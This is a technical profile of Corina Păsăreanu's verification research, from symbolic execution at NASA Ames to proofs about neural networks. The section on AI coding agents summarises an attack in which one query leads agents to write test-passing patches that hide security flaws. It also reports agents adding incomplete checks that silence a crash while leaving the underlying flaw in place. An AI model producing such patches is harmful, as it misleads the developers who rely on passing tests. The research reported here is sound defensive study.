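# Corina Păsăreanu: from symbolic execution at NASA Ames to the assurance of neural networks

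## Training, posts and honours

Corina S. Păsăreanu is a Romanian-American computer scientist who works at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and at CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's institute for security and privacy. She develops automated methods that find errors in software or prove that it has none. Until about 2017 she applied them mostly to ordinary code, much of it in Java, and since then she has also worked on neural networks. A neural network is a program that computes its answer by passing numbers through layers of simple units, whose settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer.

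Păsăreanu's career matters to the assurance of AI because she moved from analysing programs to analysing neural networks. Engineers now put these networks into vehicles and aircraft, where a wrong answer can kill people, and no reviewer can read a network line by line like a program. In the abstract for Formal Methods Europe's *FormaliSE 2020 keynote*, she explained that engineers often estimate a network's behaviour statistically, and that such estimates may understate the effect of improbable inputs. She proposed calculating the probabilities precisely by symbolic analysis, a family of methods she had long used on programs, and tried the idea on ACAS-Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The bibliography *Corina Pasareanu* lists at least 226 papers from 1998 to 2026. The first about neural networks, *DeepSafe*, dates from 2017.

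### Properties, model checking and abstraction

A property, or specification, is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. "The program never divides by zero" is a property because every run either satisfies it or breaks it, whereas "The autopilot is safe" is too vague to check.

A model checker tests whether a property holds by searching every state a system can reach. A state consists of the value of every variable and the point that each part of the program has reached. The checker starts from the system's initial state and computes every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, until it finds no new ones. If no reachable state breaks the property, the search amounts to a proof. If one does, the checker outputs a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to that state, and a programmer can follow it to the fault. Testing covers only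 the inputs that testers choose, so it can miss errors that other inputs would trigger.

Software is difficult to model-check because it can have so many states. A single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible values, and two have about 18 billion billion combinations. Some programs have infinitely many states. In a lecture at the University of Washington, Notkin (2011) gave the classic example of recognising nested parentheses, which has no finite set of states because the program must track how many are open and that count has no upper limit. Model-checking software therefore requires a finite model of it, and Notkin added that people who use such a model must also understand what it leaves out.

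Abstraction is the usual way to get such a model. It replaces the system with a simpler one that keeps all of its behaviours and may add others that the real system lacks. The added behaviours cause false alarms, which model checkers otherwise avoid. In her slides *Symbolic PathFinder*, Păsăreanu organised the field around this trade-off. Testing may miss errors. Model checking is exhaustive but scales poorly, while static analysis, which examines code without running it, scales well but may report errors that do not exist.

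### The thesis and Bandera

Păsăreanu took her first two degrees in Bucharest, completing a bachelor's in 1994 and a master's a year later at the Politehnica University, where her subject was computer science. She earned her doctorate in 2001 at Kansas State University under Matthew Dwyer, who had joined the faculty in August 1995. Dwyer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a $458,000 NASA grant, from 1998 to 2000, for research on her subject, the construction of finite-state models.

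Her thesis, *Abstraction and Modular Reasoning for the Verification of Software*, addressed the problem of false alarms. For example, suppose a program sets x to 5 and y to −3, adds them to get z, and requires z to be greater than zero. The real program always passes, since z is 2. To save space, a model of the program might keep only the sign of each number, which gives each variable three possible values (negative, zero, positive) instead of 4.3 billion. Adding two positives still gives a positive, but a positive plus a negative could have any sign. The checker therefore has to try all three signs for z. The requirement fails for two of them, so the checker reports a counterexample that cannot happen in the real program.

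The model keeps every real behaviour of the program but may add others, so a proof that holds for the model also holds for the program. When the model fails, someone still has to check whether the program can fail in the same way. That can take a person hours if the counterexample is long and the program has several threads.

Păsăreanu's *Selected Presentations* lists a 2001 talk on finding feasible counterexamples, meaning those that the real program can produce. The work, with Dwyer and Willem Visser of NASA Ames, offered two methods. In the first, the model checker searches only along runs where the abstraction never requires a guess, so any violation it finds is real. In the example above, it would stop at the addition, where the sign of z is open, and would never report the false failure. The second method takes a counterexample from the model and replays it step by step with the actual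 values. With 5 and −3, the replay gives 2, which does not match the negative or zero result in the model's run, so the reported failure is false. Neither method is complete, because a real error may lie beyond a guess, and a replay checks one counterexample without ruling out others.

Modular reasoning, the other subject of the thesis, means checking one part of a program by itself. The checker needs a stand-in for everything around that part, and if the stand-in can do anything, the checker reports false alarms. For example, a storage buffer that works in the real program will fail if the stand-in removes an item before one has been added. The verifier can rule this out by assuming that nothing reads from an empty buffer, then checking separately that the rest of the program respects that assumption. Păsăreanu was presenting case studies of this approach by 1999, and later, at Ames, she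 helped automate the search for suitable assumptions.

While she was a student, she and six others also created Bandera, a tool for model-checking Java programs. In *Bandera*, Corbett, Dwyer and colleagues (2000) identified constructing a finite-state model as the chief obstacle to applying model checkers to software. People had been writing such models by hand, which was slow, and a mistake in the model could hide a fault in the program. Bandera produced the model from the Java source. The user stated a property, and the tool removed the statements that could not affect it, which is called slicing. It then replaced large data types with small abstract ones, such as the signs above, and translated the result into the input language of an existing model checker. If the checker found a counterexample, Bandera traced it back to the lines of the original program. Kansas State University's *Related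 Projects* describes the resulting models as "safe" and "compact". In this field, a safe model omits no behaviour relevant to the property, so a proof about it can be trusted.

### Employers at NASA Ames

Păsăreanu's first job after her doctorate was as a researcher at NASA Ames, according to Dwyer's page about former students. She has stayed there since, in a group now called Robust Software Engineering. According to NASA's *Robust Software Engineering*, the group develops automated tools to make mission software more reliable. Its projects include Java PathFinder, a model checker for compiled Java programs, and SafeDNN, which concerns the safety of deep neural networks.

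At Ames, Păsăreanu worked for a series of outside employers rather than for NASA itself, according to the affiliations on her papers, and colleagues had similar arrangements. *Generalized Symbolic Execution for Model Checking and Testing* (2003), by Khurshid, Păsăreanu and Visser, lists her at Kestrel Technology LLC and Visser at a research institute on the same site. She is also listed at Kestrel on *Verifying Time Partitioning in the DEOS Scheduling Kernel*, by Penix, Visser and colleagues, which describes an experiment on a real-time operating system from Honeywell. The team checked whether any task could take processor time that belonged to another, to see if a model checker could find a subtle error that Honeywell's own reviewers had already caught. The model checker found the error, with the team using as little abstraction as possible.

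By about 2005 Păsăreanu worked for QSS, which is her affiliation on *Test Input Generation for Red-Black Trees using Abstraction*, a paper with Visser and Pelanek. Her affiliation is Perot Systems on the slides for *Symbolic Execution and Model Checking for Testing*, a 2007 talk she prepared with Visser and gave herself.

Records of her affiliation conflict from 2009. The proceedings of an April 2009 symposium, NASA (2009), list her among the organisers under NASA Ames. In June, NASA's database entry for Pasareanu and Visser (2009), *A Survey of New Trends in Symbolic Execution for Software Testing*, gives Perot Systems Government Services, but Păsăreanu and Visser's published version gives NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon. The September 2010 database entry for Pasareanu and Rungta (2010), *Symbolic PathFinder*, gives SGT, Inc. A few months later, the biography on ICSE 2011's *Corina Pasareanu*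 page describes her as a senior researcher at Ames affiliated with Carnegie Mellon's Silicon Valley campus.

An out-of-date entry in NASA's database could explain why Perot Systems appears in June 2009, but not why SGT, a new name, appears after Carnegie Mellon. She more likely held a university appointment and a contractor's post at the same time. On the website of her Carnegie Mellon research group, VeriS, she described her position more simply, writing that the university employed her and that she did her research at Ames. The page is undated, but it lists her as an ACM Distinguished Scientist, a title she received in 2016, so it dates from that year or later.

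KBR, a Houston engineering and services company, announced an agreement to buy Stinger Ghaffarian Technologies (SGT) on 23 February 2018 (KBR, 2018). The purchase closed that April, and GovConWire's *KBR Closes Stinger Ghaffarian Technologies Buy; Stuart Bradie Comments* (2018) reported that KBR would fold the business into its government services arm, KBRwyle. Păsăreanu's profile for CAIN 2025, a conference on AI engineering, lists her affiliations as "CMU, NASA, KBR" (*Corina Pasareanu*, CAIN 2025). The KBR post is most probably a continuation of her post at SGT.

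She is an Associate Research Professor at CyLab and has held a courtesy appointment in Carnegie Mellon's department of electrical and computer engineering. The most recent firmly dated source for her CyLab title is the biography for her FormaliSE keynote, from July 2020. Dwyer's page, which includes doctoral graduates from 2024, lists the same title.

### Honours, service and collaborators

Software engineering conferences often honour papers a decade or more after publication, so most of Păsăreanu's awards are for work from her first ten years of research. In 2010 the Bandera paper won the Most Influential Paper Award of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), which goes each year to a paper from the conference ten years earlier. It also won that year's Impact Paper Award from ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).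 Some biographical accounts date the paper to 1998, but ICSE's list of winners places it at the 2000 conference, as the ten-year rule requires.

Three more awards came in 2018:

- The International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) gave its Retrospective Impact Paper Award to *Test Input Generation with Java PathFinder*, from 2004. According to ACM SIGSOFT's *ISSTA 2018* (2018), the paper's main contribution was an efficient way to generate tests for code that handles complex data.
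- The Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE) chose *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, from 2002, as its most influential paper. ASE's *Most Influencial Papers* lists Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Howard Barringer as her co-authors.
- The ESEC/FSE conference, another of the field's main meetings, gave a Test of Time Award to *Differential Symbolic Execution*, from 2008, as the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Faculty earn Test of Time paper award* (2018) reported. Elbaum, in *FSE Test of Time Award*, describes it as a technique that works out precisely how a change to a program alters its behaviour, and saves effort because two versions of a program are mostly alike.

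In 2021 the 2003 paper with Khurshid and Visser won the Test of Time Award of ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software. The committee wrote in ETAPS's *Test of Time Award* that before 2003, people who wanted to verify real software usually had to devise abstractions and derive a model from them. The paper, published within two years of Păsăreanu's doctorate on abstraction, showed that symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many inputs at once, made that step unnecessary.

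The ACM elected her a Fellow in its class of 2023 "for contributions to the development and application of symbolic execution and compositional verification", according to the citation reprinted in TMCnet's *2023 ACM Fellows* (2024). Compositional verification is another name for the modular reasoning in her thesis. The citation does not mention neural networks. Amazon Science's *Corina Pasareanu* lists two Amazon Research Awards, also for work on conventional software. The 2022 project aimed to make Rust programs easier to verify, and the 2023 project aimed to prove that cryptographic software does not leak secrets through its running time.

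She was a general co-chair of the first NASA Formal Methods Symposium in 2009 and a co-chair of ASE in 2011. She was also an associate editor of the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* for some years. She sat on the Test of Time committee at ESEC/FSE 2023 and co-chaired the conference's work on diversity and inclusion, according to Researchr's *Corina S. Pasareanu*. She was on the ETAPS award committee in 2025 and 2026.

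Păsăreanu published with Dwyer from her student years until 2017. She began publishing with Visser in 2001 and with Khurshid in 2003, and the three gave a joint talk at ISSTA in 2018 looking back on their work on test generation. She worked on the verification of components with Giannakopoulou, a colleague at Ames, from 2002 until at least 2018, when their chapter on it appeared in the *Handbook of Model Checking*. Divya Gopinath, a member of the same NASA group, has been her main partner on neural networks since 2017. Since about 2018 she has worked with Yannic Noller on fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically varied inputs, and dblp's *Corina S. Pasareanu* page lists two of their joint papers under 2024.

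## Symbolic execution of programs

When Păsăreanu finished her doctorate in 2001, Java PathFinder was already two years old. Its builders at NASA Ames included Willem Visser, Klaus Havelund, Guillaume Brat, SeungJoon Park and Flavio Lerda, who wrote *Model Checking Programs* (Visser, Havelund and colleagues, 2003). The tool runs a compiled Java program in its own version of the Java virtual machine, the software that normally executes such programs. This version stores the states it reaches and can return to an earlier one to try a different choice, such as letting another thread run first. This lets it find deadlocks, where threads wait for each other forever, and errors that the program fails to handle.

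Java PathFinder was much weaker on input data. To check a program that reads an altitude, it had to try the possible altitudes one by one. Păsăreanu's work on the tool centred on symbolic execution, which covers many values in a single run.

### Path conditions and constraint solving

James King and Lori Clarke each published the idea of symbolic execution in 1976. In *Symbolic Execution and Software Testing* (2012), Păsăreanu credits both and attributes the later revival of interest to better algorithms, faster computers and better constraint solvers.

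In symbolic execution, each input starts as a symbol with no particular value, and the program's variables hold expressions built from those symbols. At a branch, the tool explores both outcomes. For each one it adds a constraint to the path condition, which describes the inputs that lead the program down that path. A constraint solver then checks whether any input satisfies the condition. If none does, the program can never take that path and the tool abandons it.

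Khurshid and colleagues illustrated this with a short program that swaps two integers, x and y, when x is greater than y. After the swap, the program fails if x − y is greater than zero. The table shows the path to the failure, with X and Y as the starting values of x and y.

| Step | x | y | Path condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X | Y | none |
| x > y is true | X | Y | X > Y |
| x = x + y | X + Y | Y | X > Y |
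| y = x − y | X + Y | X | X > Y |
| x = x − y | Y | X | X > Y |
| x − y > 0 is true | Y | X | X > Y and Y − X > 0 |

The last condition requires X to be greater than Y and Y to be greater than X. The solver finds that no values satisfy it, so the program can't reach the failure. Two paths remain, one where X ≤ Y and one where the swap happens and the program ends normally. The solver can supply an input for each, such as (0, 0) and (1, 0), and those two tests cover every path the program can take.

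This conclusion holds if x and y are integers of unlimited size, as the solver in the 2003 work assumed. Java's 32-bit integers, however, wrap around when a result is out of range. If x starts at 2,147,483,647 and y at −2, the final subtraction wraps around to a positive number and the real program fails. A symbolic proof can therefore be relied on only if the solver models the program's arithmetic accurately. Symbolic PathFinder later added solvers that can represent fixed-width integers.

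### Linked data and test generation

King's original system handled programs with a fixed number of integer variables, but Java programs mostly work on objects that refer to one another. In a linked list, for example, each node holds a value and a reference to the next node. The list can have any length and can loop back on itself, so a single symbol can't represent all its possible shapes.

The 2003 paper's solution was lazy initialization. The tool starts with one node whose fields are blank and fills in a field only when the program first reads it. A number field gets a new symbol. For a reference field, the tool tries every possibility in turn: null (no object), a new node with blank fields, and each node it has already created.

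One example analyzed this way is a method that swaps the first two nodes of a list if they are out of order. The method reads the first node's reference to the next node, which could be null, a new node, or the first node itself. Later it reads the second node's reference, which has four cases because there are now two existing nodes it could point to. The analysis took seven symbolic executions, which together represent every possible run on lists of any length, because the method never reads further down the list. With the method's null check deleted, the tool reported that a one-node list would crash the method. Requiring the input list to have no loops eliminated three of the seven executions.

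Because the method ran inside a model checker, it could also vary the order in which threads run. One test used a faulty sorting program in which each thread handles one pair of neighbouring nodes and may make only a limited number of swaps. In 11 seconds the tool found a list of three values, X > Y > Z, and an order of events that left the list unsorted because the first thread used up its only swap too early. Khurshid, Păsăreanu and Visser later described the 2003 approach as the first in software model checking that could, in principle, test both a program's data and its control, in *Test Input Generation with Java PathFinder* (2018), a retrospective on their 2004 paper of the same name.

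They also compared symbolic execution with ordinary model checking on an altitude switch, a flight control component of 1,800 lines that receives a series of altitude readings. They limited the ordinary model checker to three readings, each between 0 and 20,000 feet, but it still ran out of memory with about a third of the program's conditions not yet covered. Symbolic execution covered every condition in 22 minutes, with no limit on the number of readings.

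*Test Input Generation with Java PathFinder* (2004), by Visser, Păsăreanu and Khurshid, focuses on generating tests, again by solving one path condition for each path. It applies the technique to the red-black tree in Java's standard library, which keeps data in order by colouring each node red or black under strict rules. A tree put together at random will usually break these rules. The tester can write them as an ordinary Java method that returns true for a valid tree, and the tool uses this method to discard invalid trees.

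The paper compared three ways to exercise both outcomes of each branch in the tree's main methods. The first was plain model checking. The second generated every valid tree up to a fixed size without looking at the code under test. The third executed that code symbolically and built only the trees needed to cover its branches.

### The 2008 flight software study

The 2003 version of the tool rewrote a program's source code to replace numbers with symbolic expressions. In *Combining Unit-level Symbolic Execution and System-level Concrete Execution for Testing NASA Software*, Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues (2008) replaced it with the tool now called Symbolic PathFinder, which leaves the program unchanged and changes how the virtual machine carries out each instruction. For example, the machine adds two numbers as usual if both have actual values, but records a symbolic sum if either is a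 symbol. A program can therefore start on actual values and switch to symbols when it reaches the component the tester wants to examine.

The team tried the tool on a prototype of the Onboard Abort Executive, software for a crewed spacecraft that NASA was designing. During ascent, the software checks whether the vehicle has broken any flight rule, decides whether to abort and picks the abort mode that is safest for the crew. The team analysed a Java model of it with about 600 lines and 65 input variables. They also wrote properties for the tool to check, for example that the software must choose an abort if and only if the vehicle breaks a flight rule.

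Symbolic PathFinder generated about 200 tests in less than a minute. The tests covered all 27 flight rules and all seven aborts, according to Păsăreanu's slides *Symbolic Execution and Probabilistic Reasoning*. Engineers had spent more than 20 hours writing tests by hand and still missed some combinations of rule and abort. Random testing triggered only a few flight rules and no aborts. A typical path condition had 70 to 85 clauses, and a random input has almost no chance of satisfying that many at once.

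Some of the first tests were physically impossible, such as one with the vehicle moving at 24,000 feet per second at an altitude of zero. The team ruled these out using constraints from NASA's engineers and ranges of values from flight simulations. They widened the ranges slightly because overly tight constraints can hide real failures.

While generating the tests, the tool found a case where the vehicle broke a flight rule but the software chose no abort, and the developers fixed it. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center then reran the tests on the next version, where one exposed a serious design error. Fixing it required changes to the flight rules, the abort code and several other modules. This is stronger evidence than the timings because the engineers responsible for the software redesigned it as a result. The timings come from one small component and from the people who built the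 tool.

Companies could use the tool too, since NASA had made Java PathFinder open source in 2005. According to NASA's *Verification Tools Secure Online Shopping, Banking* (2010), researchers at Fujitsu tried Symbolic PathFinder on web applications and found that it could treat numbers, true-or-false values and linked data as symbolic inputs, but not text, which is mostly what shopping and banking sites receive. Fujitsu added support for symbolic text, partly to find security holes that attackers exploit by entering unexpected strings, and released the extension as open source.

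### Probabilities and information leaks

A path condition shows whether an error can happen, but in many systems engineers also need to know how likely it is. In 2012, Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser published a method for calculating this, called probabilistic symbolic execution. Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser brought reliability analysis to Symbolic PathFinder in 2013. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of a path is the number of inputs that satisfy its condition divided by the total number of possible inputs.

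Păsăreanu's slides give the example of a program with two inputs, a spin speed and a pressure, each with 100 possible values. The program fails when the speed is above 70 and the pressure is above 80. These conditions cover 30 speeds and 20 pressures, so 600 of the 10,000 combinations (6%) lead to failure. Programs called model counters compute such counts for linear constraints without listing every input.

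Real inputs are rarely equally likely, so the user can divide them into scenarios and give each a probability. The tool also reports the probability of paths that it did not follow to the end, which shows how incomplete the analysis is. For the Onboard Abort Executive, with 30 scenarios and 3,754 paths, the tool took 20.5 seconds to calculate that the probability of a flight without an abort was above 0.9999999. An error in the probabilities assigned to the scenarios would make that figure inaccurate.

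Păsăreanu and her colleagues used the same counts to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. Suppose the secret is one of 100 equally likely values, 10 of which pass a check, and an observer learns only whether the secret passes. If it passes, which happens 10% of the time, 10 candidates remain and the observer gains log₂(100/10), or about 3.32 bits. If it fails, 90 candidates remain and the observer gains log₂(100/90), or about 0.15 bits. On average, the observer gains 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify the secret.

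The observer might learn about the secret through a side channel, without seeing the program's answer. A side channel is another observable feature of a run, such as its running time or memory use, that depends on the secret. To look for side channels, Symbolic PathFinder explores the program's paths and groups them by what an observer would see. A model counter then counts how many possible secrets lead to each group.

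Păsăreanu's slides apply this to a program that compares a four-bit guess with a four-bit password, one bit at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. The answer, right or wrong, reveals about 0.34 bits on average. The running time reveals 1.875 bits, because it shows how many bits matched before the mismatch. An attacker can use it to find the password one bit at a time, so the number of guesses grows in proportion to the password's length rather than exponentially. The remedy is to compare all four bits every time.

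### Too many paths and hard constraints

The number of paths can double with every branch, so a program with 30 independent branches can have more than a billion. A loop whose length depends on the input can produce infinitely many. Symbolic PathFinder therefore stops at a set depth and can miss errors beyond it.

In a 2019 competition for verification tools, Symbolic PathFinder gave 337 correct answers, more than any other entrant, according to *Symbolic Pathfinder for SV-COMP* by Noller, Păsăreanu and colleagues. It lost points for six wrong answers. In some cases, it stopped too soon and reported a faulty program as correct. Most of the others were false alarms about programs that handle text, because the team had entered late and had not supplied a solver for text.

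Some constraints are also too hard for a solver. In an example from Păsăreanu's 2012 slides, a program fails if y equals x × x × x, and the solver cannot handle the multiplication. DART, a method Godefroid and colleagues published in 2005, avoids this problem by running the program on actual values while collecting the constraints. If x is 3, the product is 27, so the tool replaces the hard expression with 27, solves for y and reaches the failure on the next run. The substitution makes the search incomplete, since it fixes x at 3 and leaves out every other value.

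*Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) combines symbolic execution with fuzzing. A fuzzer is fast because it only runs the program, but it seldom gets past a branch that requires a very specific input. Symbolic execution can solve for that input but is slow. Badger runs the two side by side to find inputs that make a program as slow as possible. An attacker could use such inputs to overload a server.

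The fuzzer passes its most promising inputs to Symbolic PathFinder, which replays them and records the branches they take. This step takes little compute because it needs no solver. Symbolic PathFinder then picks a promising point in the record, explores branches that no input has taken, and solves for inputs that reach them. It sends back any inputs that make the program slower or cover new code, and the fuzzer varies those.

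The authors compared Badger with each of its two components running alone, in five-hour runs. For an insertion sort of 64 numbers, Badger took 61 minutes to match the slowdown that the fuzzer alone reached in 219. For an image processor from DARPA, the US military's research agency, Badger generated a four-pixel image that took 40 times as much work to process as the starting input, the theoretical maximum. The fuzzer alone did slightly better on two programs, a quicksort and a hash table. The authors acknowledged that the speed comparison somewhat favours Badger, because it used two processes while each component used one.

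### Code written by AI agents

Since 2025 Păsăreanu has also worked on code written by large language models, which are neural networks trained on text. A coding agent lets such a model edit files, run tests and use other tools with little supervision. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argued that these agents need to earn at least as much trust as human programmers. People trust a colleague's code partly because of the colleague's reputation and because they can ask that person questions. An agent offers less of this, so they wanted it to supply evidence along with its code.

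They described several kinds of evidence. An agent can generate tests, including the expected results, from a written description of the task. It can also work out what each function in an existing program is meant to do and use that to justify its changes. The strongest evidence is a formal proof, which the agent writes with the code and a separate program checks. They expected language models to take over much of the work of such proofs, which used to demand too much effort from programmers. They also proposed guardrails that screen the agent's inputs for malicious instructions and its output for security flaws.

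The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiments. The version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2026), said that fully automated AI engineers were not yet widely deployed in industry. That was already out of date when it appeared, and another paper Păsăreanu co-wrote, *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026), starts from the observation that people increasingly trust agents to fix bugs on their own.

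Peng and colleagues examined the weakest of those forms of evidence, that a patch passes its tests. They showed that an attacker can get an agent to write a patch that fixes the bug and passes every test but also contains a security flaw. The attacker needs only one query and no access to the model's internals. All 12 agent-model combinations they tried were vulnerable. When the OpenHands agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time for one type of flaw, which exposes private information.

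GPT-5 Mini is no longer a leading model, but newer agents also write unsafe patches, even without an attacker. *PatchBench* (2026), by another group, asked agents to repair security flaws and then tested the patches on related attacks and on normal inputs. Most patches stopped the crash in the original report, but many failed the wider tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, wrote 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed the wider tests. In 41 of them, the agent had added an incomplete check near the crash, so other inputs could still trigger the underlying flaw.

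## Analysing neural networks from the inside

In 2017 Păsăreanu began applying program analysis to neural networks, mostly with Divya Gopinath, in the NASA Ames project called SafeDNN. The methods could work on networks because many are, in effect, programs made of simple arithmetic and "if" statements.

### Networks as programs

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. In a very common design, called ReLU, it then outputs max(0, z), which in code is "if z is greater than zero, return z; otherwise return zero". The neuron is on in the first case and off in the second. An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and off for that input, and it corresponds to the path an input takes through a program.

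Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The path condition is a list of linear inequalities, which constraint solvers handle well. These networks also have no loops, so in some ways they are easier to analyse than Java programs.

The difficulty is the number of paths, since n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. Each of the networks in ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has only 300 neurons, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of them can never occur, but a solver has to work out which. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time.

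Besides the problem of size, a verifier often has no property to check. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* that developers train networks on examples, often without writing down what the network must do. No one fully understands why a network gives a particular answer either, which makes it hard to approve for use in a car or an aircraft.

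Researchers often use local robustness in place of a written specification. A network F is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ within ε of x. Many networks fail this test. A change too small for a person to see can make an image classifier give a different answer, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

### DeepSafe

Local robustness does not specify which inputs to check or how large ε should be. Requiring the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs would be wrong, because the correct answer has to change somewhere. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used labelled data to find regions where the answer should stay the same.

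DeepSafe first groups the labelled inputs by distance, then splits any group with mixed labels until each group has only one. It draws a sphere around the centre of each group, with a radius equal to the average distance of the group's members from the centre. For each wrong label, it then uses Reluplex, a solver that Katz and others built for ReLU networks, to check whether any input in the sphere scores at least as high for that label as for the right one. If there is no such input for any wrong label, the network is robust throughout the sphere. Otherwise, Reluplex supplies an example.

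Checking one label at a time makes partial guarantees possible. For example, proving that a traffic-light classifier never labels red as green is useful even if it sometimes labels green as yellow.

The team tested one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). From about 2.7 million labelled inputs, DeepSafe formed 7,100 groups with more than one member. The team ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 regions safe, found counterexamples in six, and ran out of time on at least some labels in 12 others. The system's developers judged some of the counterexamples to be real errors, but in borderline situations of little importance.

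The 18 proofs cover only part of each sphere. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so the team had it check a diamond-shaped region inside each sphere instead. In five dimensions, that region fills only about 5% of the sphere's volume.

Results were worse on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. None of the ten regions tested was safe. In eight of them, the solver found a counterexample for every wrong digit.

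### Symbolic execution of a single image

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) avoided the explosion of paths by following only the path of one known input. Their tool, DeepCheck, translates a network into an ordinary program, runs it on an image and tracks how each pixel affects the result. The score for each label is then a weighted sum of the pixels, and the formula holds for every image with the same activation pattern. DeepCheck multiplies each pixel's weight by its value to find which pixels contributed most to the answer.

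DeepCheck also looks for single pixels that can change the answer. It replaces one pixel with a symbol and leaves the others as they are. It then uses a solver to search for a value for that pixel that keeps the activation pattern the same but gives another label the highest score.

The team tried this on a small MNIST network with 92% accuracy, using one image of each digit. Every image had at least one vulnerable pixel, and the image of a 7 had 47. Turning one pixel black made the network classify a 3 as an 8. Finding that pixel took 346 attempts when scanning the image row by row, but 21 when trying pixels in order of their contribution. No image needed more than 21 attempts in that order.

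The list of important pixels added little, because the weights are the network's gradients, which other explanation methods already used. The new part was using a solver to find the pixel changes. If the solver finds none, the image may still be vulnerable, because a different pixel value could switch some neurons on or off and put the image on a path that DeepCheck did not examine.

### Activation patterns as specifications

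In their 2019 work on property inference, Gopinath and colleagues addressed the missing specification by looking for activation patterns that guarantee a particular output. Their method became a tool called Prophecy.

Their small example illustrates this with a network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Neuron A computes x₁ − x₂ and neuron B computes x₁ + x₂, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. From those outputs, neuron C computes 0.5A − 0.2B and neuron D computes −0.5A + 0.1B, again with zero replacing any negative result. The network outputs "class 1" if C is greater than D, and "class 2" if D is greater.

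| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | class 1 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | class 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | class 1 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | class 2 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | class 2 |

When both A and B are on, the answer can be either class. When A is on and B is off, both examples give class 1, and we can prove that every such input does. x₁ − x₂ is positive because A is on, and B contributes nothing because it is off. C therefore receives 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and D receives the negative of that, so D outputs zero. C is therefore greater than D, and the answer is class 1.

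On a real network, the tool records the activation patterns of many inputs and trains a decision tree to find patterns that predict a particular answer. Reluplex then tries to prove that every input matching the pattern gets that answer. If it finds a counterexample, the tool adds more neurons to the pattern and tries again.

For one ACAS Xu network, the tool learned 25 patterns in four and a half minutes. One pattern, in the fifth of six layers, matched 109,417 of the 384,221 sample inputs, all with the answer "clear of conflict". To get a proof, the team had to tighten this pattern until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so the proven version may cover far fewer inputs.

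The pattern was still useful for splitting a hard proof in two. To show that a set of flight situations always leads to "clear of conflict", the team proved that those situations produce the pattern and that the pattern produces the answer. For one property this took 7 minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. For another, the direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. The pattern covered only some of that property's inputs, so the team checked the rest in separate pieces, the longest of which took 2 hours 10 minutes. The pieces ran in parallel, so the saving in total computation was smaller than the saving in time.

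The method also revealed rules that nobody had written down. For example, the network advised "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft was at a certain distance, angle and heading, regardless of the two aircraft's speeds. Experts on the system confirmed that this rule was correct and said it was new to them.

The small network above also illustrates the principle Păsăreanu and her colleagues used in 2020 to calculate probabilities for ACAS Xu. If x₁ and x₂ are equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the inputs that turn A on and B off make up a quarter of the possibilities, so class 1 has a probability of at least 25%. Calculations like this require a great deal of computation when there are many patterns.

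### The value of robustness proofs

By 2023 researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, but few companies used defences that came with a proof. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), a position paper that Păsăreanu co-wrote, argues that this research should continue. ℓp refers to a family of ways to measure the distance between two inputs.

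Critics had objected that real attackers rarely control every pixel and don't limit themselves to tiny changes. They can, for example, put a sticker on a stop sign. The paper answered that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that the same methods extend to some larger changes, such as rotating an image by a limited angle. It added that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and that a second network used to judge similarity could itself be fooled. This is a good reason to require robustness to small changes, though a network that has it may still fail on a sign with a sticker.

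Another objection was that a network is only one part of a larger system, so making it robust may not make the system safer. The paper replied that more accurate vision networks had led to stronger safety guarantees for whole systems, and that networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. This is its weakest argument, because a correlation between robustness and accuracy does not show that improving one improves the other.

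A robustness proof also covers only the inputs near the one checked. For a broader guarantee, developers can measure the share of test inputs on which the network is both correct and provably robust. A theorem shows that no attack limited to ε can push the network's expected accuracy below its true rate of correct and certified answers, provided that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart and the correct label never changes within ε of a normal input. Alternatively, the system can check each input as it arrives and refuse to answer when the proof fails, though an attacker could exploit this by causing many refusals.

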